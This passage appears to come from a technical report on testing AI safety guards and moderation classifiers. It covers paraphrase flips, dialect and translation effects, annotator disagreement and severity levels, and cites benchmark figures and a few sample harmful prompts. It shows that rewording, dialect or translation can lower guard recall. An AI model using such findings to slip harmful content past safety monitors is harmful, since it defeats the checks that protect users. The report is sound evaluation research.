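| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Responses that a guard rated clearly safe almost never flipped. A response counts as flipped if even one paraphrase deviates, so the high figures for unsafe responses are less alarming than they look. If a response had ten paraphrases, each with an independent 5% chance of flipping, it would count as flipped 40% of the time. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that some of the unsafe groups were very small, yet the averages weight all three groups equally.

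The grouping also makes it risky to compare these rates between guards. Pinneri and Louizos rescaled the guards' scores with a formula that cannot change any verdict, yet ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous responses fell from 50% to 3% because responses had moved from one group to another.

The extra training uses no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the researchers compute a target score *p̂* and adjust the guard to bring its scores *p<sub>i</sub>* closer to it, by minimising

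$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Using the mean of the scores as the target usually produced the fewest flips, but largely by pushing all scores towards "safe". A guard that labels everything safe would be perfectly consistent but would miss all harmful content. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, fell by about 1% of its starting value. Using the median reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

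Pinneri and Louizos therefore devised a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which lies among the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th. With this target, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81% of their starting values, and accuracy rose in five of the six guards. The reported average improvement in accuracy of about 2.5% is relative to the starting values and equals 1.6 percentage points. ShieldGemma was still wrong on about half of the benchmark.

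The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among clearly safe responses became more common in three of the six guards, rising from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Reducing flips can also lower accuracy. In *PSF-Med* (2026), switching off one internal feature of a medical image model reduced its flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and its accuracy by 1.3 points.

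### When a flip is an error

An automatic paraphrase may change a text's meaning or severity. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning*, an official-sounding sentence about people having to return to their national jurisdictions became a blunt demand that they go back to their own country, and Llama Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. A human moderator might also consider the blunt version worse, so the lower score may not be an error. In another example, an instruction to let nobody in became one to prevent unauthorised access, which is a different and more innocent request, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

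Other flips are much harder to defend. A response that proposed isolating people with intellectual disabilities from society scored 0.26. A politer version made the same discriminatory proposal, claiming that isolation was for their own protection, and scored 0.87.

The number of faulty paraphrases that got through the filter is uncertain. Pinneri and Louizos tested their automatic judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning by the human ratings. Its precision exceeded 90% only at a very strict setting, where it missed over 90% of the genuine matches. But only about a quarter of all the test pairs were close in meaning, and the share among generated paraphrases is probably higher. If that share were 80%, a judge with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 96%. However, the judge had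 also written the paraphrases, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

Faulty paraphrases make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. When paraphrases serve as the placebo, as in the gender experiment, faulty ones can instead hide a real sensitivity to the edit being tested. The remedy in both cases is to have people label the edited items without seeing the original labels. If the model changes its verdict but the human label stays the same, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the label shows which. If the label also changes, the model may be right to change its verdict.

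### Which edits matter, and for which models

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) included this kind of human check. GPT-4o made 17 types of edit to existing test items, producing about 100 edited items per type for each task. On the classification tasks, four annotators judged each item, rejected those where the edit was missing or unnatural, and relabelled the rest. For most edit types, they rejected 10% to 30% of the items.

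Some edits change the label, so *FLUKE* counts changes in correctness instead of changes in verdict. Its "unrobustness" score is the percentage of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table gives averages across models.

| Edit | Finding names in a text | Working out whom a pronoun means | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
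| Changed punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Names from less familiar regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Natural rewording generally did more damage than typing errors, so a tester who only scrambles letters would miss most of the problems. HateCheck's tests of deliberate misspelling are a different case. Negation often changes the right answer, so its high scores in the table reflect models failing to notice a change in meaning, much as they do on contrast sets. No edit was harmful across all six tasks, and none of the tasks was moderation, so a moderation team can't use this table to tell which edits will cause errors in its own classifier.

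Newer models were not always steadier. GPT-5 had the lowest average score on pronouns, at 7.7, but DeepSeek R1 did worse than BERT at finding names, with 13.0 against 7.4. In mathematics, the largest version of Llama 3.1 scored 2 for spelling errors and 18 for negation, compared with 10 and 22 for the smallest. With 100 items per cell, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 current guard models, which approve or block the actions of AI agents. They reworded the user's request in six ways, including typing errors and a human paraphrase, without changing the action. No general-purpose model's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points. For the four guards built for this job, the average excess ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points. Translating the request had larger effects.

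This test is milder than rewording the text that a guard has to judge, and a steady verdict isn't always a good sign. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers reworded the user's request and when they withheld it altogether, because the request played no part in its decisions.

Rewording the policy, and not just the item, can also change a model's verdicts. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a paraphrase of the moderation instructions cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 49%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 1%. On another benchmark, the same kind of change barely affected Qwen2.5-7B. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two newer models increasingly detailed versions of a policy, and 95% and 96% of their verdicts on random posts stayed the same throughout. But most random posts are probably harmless under any version of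 the policy, so a platform that plans to reword its instructions would learn more by comparing verdicts on borderline posts.

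## Changing the language or dialect

A tester can also rewrite an item in another dialect or translate it into another language. As with a paraphrase, the right verdict should usually stay the same, but this is harder to check because few testers speak every variety they test. A phrase can also be friendly in one community and rude in another. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the language itself from the effects of changed meaning and doubtful original labels.

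### Tweets in African American English

In 2019, two teams reported that hate speech classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. Many African Americans and some other people use this dialect. Both teams identified it with a statistical model that had used census data and tweet locations to learn which words are typical of each demographic group.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and ran them on tweets by users whose language the statistical model classed as strongly "black-aligned" or "white-aligned". The classifier trained on the same collection of 25,000 tweets as BERT A, the older of the HateCheck classifiers, labelled 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5%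 and 1.9% of the white-aligned tweets. Classifiers trained on each of the other four collections also applied at least one abusive label more often to black-aligned tweets, though the gap was sometimes small. For example, one classifier labelled 3.2% of black-aligned tweets and 2.3% of white-aligned tweets as harassment.

Nobody had labelled these tweets, so we can't tell from the comparison how many of the flags were wrong. One group may simply have used words that the classifiers associated with abuse more often. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among tweets that shared one of these words. The gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear.

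Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used labelled tweets, so they could count false alarms. Their classifier, trained on the same 25,000-tweet collection, called 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive, but only 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). This is possible because nearly all the tweets in that dialect were labelled "offensive". If more than an eighth had not been, the false alarms alone would have pushed the error rate above 5.7%. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

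Some of the errors in the 46.3% may be less serious ones, in which the classifier called a hateful tweet merely offensive. The collection labels hate speech separately, and about a quarter of the tweets not labelled offensive have that label. But the gap also appeared on ordinary tweets, where the classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones, so the gap doesn't depend on guessing the dialect.

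Some of the error may be in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. The share was 33.1% among workers who were told the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't show which labels were right. But if the original labels exaggerate how offensive the dialect is, a random held-out test won't reveal the error, because a classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes is scored as correct.

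### Dialect or mere unfamiliarity?

These classifiers are old, and the tweets in the two dialects also differed in topic. Kim and colleagues avoided the difference in topic in 2026 by comparing versions of the same prompt. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five varieties of English. They tested three filters that screen prompts before they reach the generator. These were NSFW-T, an open-source classifier from 2022 whose false alarms are described in the report's first section, LatentGuard, from 2024, and OpenAI's current moderation service.

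Dialect affected the filters differently. NSFW-T raised far more false alarms on African American and Chicano English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful ones in dialect. Its recall was only 30.0% on Standard American English and fell to 25.4% on Jamaican English. LatentGuard flagged more of the harmful prompts in African American English, 52.4% compared with 37.3%. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so the filter gave better protection in that dialect.

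A filter might react to dialect only because the text is unlike its training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues made a control version of each prompt by adding random typing errors to the Standard English original. They used CLIP, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how far the dialect version was from the original. A search procedure then added or removed errors until the misspelled version was about equally far away:

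$$\text{sim}(x, x_{\text{typo}}) \approx \text{sim}(x, x_{\text{dialect}})$$

Here *x* is the original prompt and sim is the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For harmless prompts in African American English, for example, the average similarity was 0.69 for the dialect version and 0.68 for the misspelled one.

If distance from familiar text were the only cause, the dialect and the typing errors should change the filter's verdicts by about the same amount. Subtracting the effect of the typing errors from the effect of the dialect leaves the part that distance does not explain. The typing errors are a control, like the placebo edits in the previous section, but they change the text as much as the dialect does.

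The table shows the changes in percentage points from Standard English, where the false-positive rates were 15.6% for NSFW-T and 3.8% for LatentGuard.

| Variety | NSFW-T false positives: dialect | NSFW-T false positives: typing errors | LatentGuard false positives: dialect | LatentGuard false positives: typing errors | OpenAI recall: dialect | OpenAI recall: typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
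| African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Typing errors, the control, hardly changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate, so unfamiliar text as such did not cause the 28-point rise for Chicano English. The harmless prompts in Indian and Singaporean English were about equally far from the originals, yet only Singaporean English led to more false positives.

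The result is weaker for the other two filters. Typing errors raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate in all five comparisons, and in three of them by more than the dialect did. Typing errors also account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall that OpenAI's service lost on Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues call the effect of typing errors negligible, which is true of NSFW-T's false-positive rate but not in general.

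The control also can't rule out every other explanation. Two versions that are equally far from the original by CLIP's measure may not be equally unfamiliar to the filter. The dialect prompts also seem more casual than the originals. In one example, a harmless description of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 on NSFW-T's scale from 0 to 1. The African American English version, which mentions "a sick jump trick and stuff", scored 0.92, and the misspelled version scored 0.04. A casual version in Standard English would help show how much of the rise came from the dialect and how much from the informal tone.

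No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate them back into Standard English, and an automatic judge gave 94.9% of the results the same severity rating as the original. This is good evidence that rewriting the prompts in dialect did not make them more harmful, but it doesn't show that they match how dialect speakers talk.

The test of OpenAI's service was repeated with two pairs of language varieties outside English. The service's recall fell from 31.9% in Standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The false-positive rate barely changed. The comparison with matched typing errors covered only the English dialects, so part of these losses may be due to unfamiliar text.

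Safeguards applied after the filter can also work less well for dialects. Without any safeguard, the image generator's pictures looked about equally harmful in every variety. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, seemed to spoil harmless pictures for 20.2% of the Standard English prompts and for 39.7% to 49.8% of the dialect ones. Kim and colleagues counted a picture as spoiled if it matched the request much less closely than the picture made without the safeguard. This measure is rough, because a change of style can also reduce the match. A method that steers the image generation instead of adding to the text spoiled about 1% or less in every variety.

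Training on dialect can reduce the penalty. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on Standard English alone. Its false-positive rates on dialect and Standard English prompts differed by 11.5 points on average, though the gap varied widely between random seeds. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

That remedy may be less effective than it looks, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts in both the training and test sets, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from two different collections. Since the retrained classifiers were almost always right, they may have learned to tell the collections apart. A platform would need to test the remedy on prompts written by real dialect speakers.

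### Translating only the user's request

A tester can change the language of a user's request without changing the step that an agent guard has to judge. An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as reading an email or making a payment, and the guard decides whether each step is safe. In LinguaGuardBench (October 2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request, leaving everything else as it was, including the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and its label. The benchmark has 1,220 labelled steps, 352 of them unsafe. The researchers used French, German, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and tested the same 19 guards as in their rewording test, though not every guard in every language.

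This design avoids a common problem in multilingual testing, where a translated insult may be milder or harsher than the original and its label may no longer be right. An unsafe payment remains unsafe whatever language the customer speaks, so a changed verdict can't be the result of a changed label.

The table shows how much more often small guard models (those with fewer than 13 billion parameters) changed their verdicts after translation than after the placebo edit.

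| Group of small guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The average rises as training data in the language become scarcer. Amharic's high figure may also be partly due to its script, the only non-Latin one among the five languages. The purpose-built guards changed more verdicts than general models of similar size, perhaps because their developers trained them mainly on English examples. But each guard ran with its own developers' instructions, while the general models shared a different set, so the instructions may explain some of the difference.

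Guards based on frontier models, the most capable general models, shifted by about one point at most. However, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested only one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Swahili and Amharic, and its verdicts did not depend on the request at all. Its stability is therefore little evidence of how well a frontier guard would understand a request in Amharic.

A changed verdict is also not always a new error. Translation lowered the five general models' recall by an average of only 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the group of languages, and raised their false positives by 0.9 points in Swahili and Amharic, so many of the changes evidently cancelled out. Larger open models, with 12 to 30 billion parameters, tended to block more harmless steps, and only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters clearly lost recall.

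The 1,220 steps come from only 58 different requests, an average of about 21 each, and a few long requests caused most of the changes. The effective sample is much smaller than 1,220, and the researchers acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's notes also repeat the request in English, so the guards had to judge a record in two languages. An agent working for a Turkish customer might keep its notes in Turkish instead.

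Demirkiran and Ernstberger work at Kontext, a security company that may have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in guards, but they published all 489,000 verdicts, so others can check the results. The Swahili and Amharic translations are harder to trust, because nobody on the team reads either language. The team used two language models to check whether the translated requests still described the same task.

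### Hard items and weak languages

Suppose a model fails on 60% of the items in a Swahili test. The items may be hard in every language, the model may be weak in Swahili, or a few translations may be wrong. The failure rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, is meant to separate them by estimating test-takers' ability and the items' difficulty together.

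In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues applied the method to chat models that receive harmful requests. They model the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first pair of round brackets holds the model's ability, and the second holds the difficulty of the prompt in that language. If they are equal, the probability of a safe response is 50%.

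| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ<sub>*j*</sub> | How safely model *j* responds in general |
| δ<sub>*jL*</sub> | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) model *j* is in language *L* than in English |
| β<sub>*i*</sub> | How difficult prompt *i* is in English |
| γ<sub>*L*</sub> | Difficulty that language *L* adds to every prompt |
| τ<sub>*iL*</sub> | Extra difficulty of prompt *i* in language *L* only |
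| α<sub>*i*</sub> | How sharply prompt *i* separates safer models from less safe ones |

In a made-up example, a model has an ability of 2 in both languages, and α is 1 for all prompts. The second language adds 0.5 to the difficulty.

| Prompt | β | τ in second language | Safe in English | Safe in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 88% | 82% |
| Hard everywhere | 2 | 0 | 50% | 38% |
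| Hard in the second language only | 0 | 2 | 88% | 38% |

The last two prompts have the same 38% rate in the second language, but the English results show that only one of them is hard in itself. The ordinary prompt shows how much difficulty the language adds to every prompt. If a particular model were weak in the language, its rates would be lower across its prompts while other models' rates stayed the same.

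Data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set γ, τ and δ to zero in English and pick 40 "anchor" prompts that seem about equally difficult in all languages. They keep τ close to zero for the anchors and assume it is small for most other prompts.

The results therefore depend on well-chosen anchors. In a simulation, the researchers made half the prompts harder or easier in some languages and checked what share of the anchors their method picked came from this half. When the changes were balanced between harder and easier, only 4% of the anchors were wrong. When all the changes made prompts harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. With changes that resembled the researchers' estimates from the real data, 27% were wrong. The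 method can find prompts that behave unusually, but if a language makes most prompts harder by different amounts, the method may confuse weakness in that language with the difficulty of individual prompts.

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 models from five companies at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and ran every prompt ten times per configuration. A language model judged the 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all those from xAI and DeepSeek, although researchers often expect models to be least safe in languages with little training data.

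Most of the 61 configurations are the same models with different settings, so they are not independent tests. With one setting per model, English was the worst language for 6 of 16 models, so the pattern remains, but in a much smaller sample. The pattern also appeared in a second set of prompts. A response could look safe because the model failed to understand the request, but when the researchers removed such responses for xAI's models, the rate of unsafe responses changed by less than one percentage point.

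The judge's reliability may also vary by language. Three language models agreed less about Javanese responses (Fleiss' kappa of 0.66) than about English ones (0.78). Two of the researchers checked 300 responses, but they had native speakers' help in only three of the ten languages and used Google Translate for most of the rest.

The full model predicted randomly withheld results with an AUC of 0.94. When the researchers withheld a whole language, the AUC was still 0.875, while the simple predictors that relied on results in that language did no better than chance. But none of the simple predictors used a prompt's average over the remaining languages. That average might also have predicted the results well, because a prompt that is hard in nine languages is probably hard in the tenth.

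A moderation team could use the same equation with "correct verdict" in place of "safe response", but it would have to estimate ability separately for violating and harmless items. MultiJail is supposed to contain only harmful prompts, so a chat model that refused everything would get the highest possible ability estimate. A guard model that flagged everything would also get the highest estimate if the test had no harmless items.

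### Translation errors

The prompt with the largest extra difficulty asks how to start a car without its key, but its Bengali translation asks how to heat a car. The models' responses to the translation counted as safe only 43% of the time, though answering a question about heating a car is not necessarily a safety failure. In another Bengali prompt, a word for medicine replaced the word for illegal drugs, so a question about drug dealing looked more like one about a pharmacy.

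Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, 11% altogether, although MultiJail's creators had described the translations as the work of native speakers. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all prompts, but six of the 50 most extreme cases had severe translation errors, compared with about two expected by chance. A few bad translations can therefore make up a disproportionate share of a language's worst failures, which a developer would look at first, even if they barely change its overall score.

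A Swahili speaker should read the prompts behind a model's worst Swahili failures before anyone retrains the model on them. Automatic quality scores are not a good substitute, because their rank correlation with native speakers' ratings averaged 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese.

### Translated and native text

Even a flawless translation may not resemble what people write in the target language. It keeps the topics, names and assumptions of the original, and it may lack the insults and abbreviations that local users prefer. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this mismatch explains why some models were least safe in English. They argue that models should do worse on translated prompts if those prompts are less familiar. But unfamiliar wording could make a cautious model refuse more often, so the argument is not conclusive.

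Native text solves this problem but makes comparison harder. If a guard catches 80% of violations in native Korean posts and 60% in native Swahili posts, the Swahili posts may be harder to classify. As a compromise, native speakers adapted the cases in Multilingual HateCheck, but its scores are still not strictly comparable between languages for the same reason. According to Zhang and colleagues, LinguaSafe, a 2025 benchmark in 12 languages, mixes translated, culturally adapted and native prompts. Only a fraction of the prompts are native, and those have no matching versions in other languages.

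Benchmarks also differ in what they translate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger contrast their design with multilingual safety tests and moderation tools such as PolyGuard (2025), which covers 17 languages, because these vary the language of the content being judged. Content moderation needs that kind of test because posts arrive in languages such as Swahili or Korean. A platform could use translated posts to check whether the language changes a guard's verdicts, and posts originally written in a language to estimate how many violations the guard misses in it.

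### When the right verdict differs

Some differences between languages are not errors by the translator or the model. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large τ, and the speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One prompt asks for a politician's Social Security number, a sensitive identifier in the United States that has no direct equivalent in some other countries. For five of the 12, a native speaker found the translation less threatening, less specific, or different in formality. The researchers did not ask about prompts with small τ, so it is unclear whether such mismatches are more common when τ is very large.

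The English labels can also be doubtful. A language model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from misusing the user's own credit card. If a model refuses that question in English but answers it in Thai, the benchmark would count the Thai response as less safe, even though it is the better one.

A moderation team that copies its English labels to translated posts assumes that readers everywhere would judge a post the same way. As with paraphrases, annotators can check this by labelling the translations without seeing the original labels, but here they should be local. A post whose label changes can still test whether the model can apply the rules in that community. The annotators should also know the dialect. In the 2019 experiment, workers who knew a tweet's dialect were less likely to call it offensive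 than a separate group who did not.

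## Borderline items and degrees of severity

Annotators who know the dialect and use the same rules still disagree about some posts. Many test sets contain few of these posts, or give them labels that look as certain as the rest. A high score on such a set is good evidence that a model handles clear cases, but weak evidence about how it handles borderline posts. Most test sets also record only whether a post breaks the rules, not how badly.

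### How test sets lose their borderline items

Teams often collect items by searching for keywords, as with BERT A's tweets, and this finds open abuse more readily than politely worded hostility. Many teams then drop the items on which annotators disagree. HateCheck reasonably does so because a functional test needs clear right answers, but dropping these items from a general test set inflates the score. Suppose annotators dispute a fifth of all posts, and a model is right on 70% of those and 97% of the rest. Its accuracy is 91.6% on the full set and 97% without the disputed posts, which it will still have to classify in use.

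Teams that keep disputed items usually reduce the votes to a majority label, so a post that six of ten annotators call toxic counts the same as one that all ten call toxic. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of about 24,000 tweets, apparently the one behind BERT A, with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% received that label unanimously. About three quarters of the tweets labeled hate speech therefore had at least one dissenter. Overall agreement could still be high because hate speech made up so little of the collection. Experienced moderators also disagree with each other, as they did on 29% of removed posts in a study of a popular Reddit forum.

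### Scoring a classifier against individual opinions

Gordon and colleagues wanted to know what share of people would agree with a classifier's decisions. Comparing each decision with every vote would judge the classifier too harshly, because annotators sometimes misread an item or briefly change their minds. The researchers therefore try to estimate each annotator's primary label, the one that person would choose most often if asked about the same item many times without remembering earlier answers.

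Some annotators in large datasets label the same item twice. Let *p* be the chance that a vote differs from the annotator's primary label. Two votes by the same person on a yes-or-no question disagree when exactly one of them is such a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement *r* gives us *p*:

$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

The researchers applied this to 1.8 million public comments from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, each with 4 to 10 votes on whether it is toxic. Few comments had enough repeated votes to be estimated individually, so they grouped comments with a similar share of toxic votes. In the group with 55% to 60% toxic votes, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 0.18.

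Random slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. If a share *s* of the votes on a comment is for "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels is

$$s^* = \frac{s-p}{1-2p}$$

and any negative result becomes zero. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, this is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 0.65. The split moves from 60–40 to about 65–35. The researchers then draw ten labels per comment at random from the corrected split and score the classifier against all ten. Whatever it decides about this comment, about a third of people or more will disagree.

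They tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network that was popular in a public competition on these comments. For comparison, they scored a hypothetical perfect predictor, which always gives the majority label and would get 1.0 on every measure in the usual test.

| Measure | LSTM, majority labels | LSTM, individual opinions | Perfect predictor, individual opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
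| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

The paper's headline figure is a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. The first number is the best published classifier's score on majority labels, and the second is the perfect predictor's score on individual opinions. The LSTM's own AUC falls by about as much.

Recall falls furthest because many toxic votes are minority votes. Suppose 100 comments get ten votes each. Eight of the comments get eight toxic votes each, or 64 in total, and the other 92 get another 64, an average of less than one each. A classifier that flags only the first eight comments has a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, close to the perfect predictor's figures. It could improve its recall only by flagging comments that few people object to, so a corrected recall of 50% doesn't mean that a classifier misses half of what a platform would want to remove.

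The perfect predictor's scores are an upper limit for accuracy but not for recall or AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the highest that any classifier could achieve. A program that flags everything has a recall of 100%. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object would have a higher AUC than the perfect predictor, which only answers yes or no.

The corrected figures are also rough. Another method of estimating slips, designed for datasets without repeated votes, raises the perfect predictor's recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC.

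Replacing the LSTM, which is long out of date, with a newer classifier can't remove disagreement in the labels. The amount of disagreement depends on the task. The perfect predictor matched 91.1% of individual opinions about what a small photograph shows, 79.5% about how adult a web page is, and 62.6% about whether an article is credible.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labels

Whether disagreement between annotators is a flaw depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive labelling, in which they all apply one written rule even if they disagree with it. They argue that a platform enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*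 (2023) gives the same advice for moderation systems.

In a small experiment, three random groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets, again from the collection behind BERT A. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

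| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, but detailed guidelines improved it substantially. Much of the disagreement in older datasets may therefore come from vague instructions. However, high agreement only shows that annotators applied the rule consistently, which they could also do with a rule that many users consider unfair.

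When labels are supposed to follow a policy, a split vote means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. The team can resolve this noise by having an expert correct the mistakes and the policy's owners rewrite the unclear passages. Until the owners do so, a post that the policy doesn't settle has no right answer, so it would be wrong to count a model's verdict on it as an error. Some gaps will always remain, even in guidelines as long as the 300-page set for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

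A platform that wants to know how users will react to a decision needs to know how annotators' judgments split, which a majority label discards. Only annotators' mistakes are noise in this case. But ten annotators are too few to represent a population. If six of ten call a post hateful, the share of the population that would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

A platform can use both kinds of label for the same post. If the policy clearly allows a post that 70% of users find hateful, a model that leaves it up has applied the policy correctly. The people who write the policy can still use the 70% figure.

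### Levels of severity

A clear violation can be mild or extremely dangerous. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades AI models' responses to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 4 (extreme risk). It has separate criteria for 11 topics, based on seven considerations, including whether a response only discusses harmful behaviour, gives instructions for it or encourages it, and whether it threatens one person or many. For privacy, an educational account of past data breaches is level 1, and general information about how intrusions work is level 2. Detailed instructions for spying on an individual are level 3, and strategies for obtaining government secrets are level 4.

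Yin and colleagues had language models write a harmful response to each request and then rewrite it at each of the four levels. Human annotators checked the versions and discarded those that didn't match the criteria. The final test set has 988 responses. On a set of 200 responses, each graded by at least three annotators, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha, which in the form used here counts confusing neighbouring levels as a smaller error, was 0.67. The difference suggests that many disagreements were only one level apart.

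The table shows the percentage of responses at each severity level that each of six models flagged as unsafe. BingoGuard is the researchers' own guard model, and GPT-4o is a general language model from 2024.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
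| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

All six models did much better at severity levels 3 and 4 than at level 2. Llama Guard 2 still missed about a third of the most severe responses, a larger share than at level 3. BingoGuard leads partly because the researchers produced its training data by much the same process as the test set.

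The low figures for level 1 aren't necessarily failures. In the criteria for hate, level 1 includes official statistics about ethnic groups and teaching material against hate speech, which most policies would allow. Yin and colleagues found that training a model to classify level 1 responses as unsafe improved results on their own test set but worsened them on others. They suspect that the other sets follow policies that count such responses as safe, and they left level 1 out of BingoGuard's training for the safe-or-unsafe decision.

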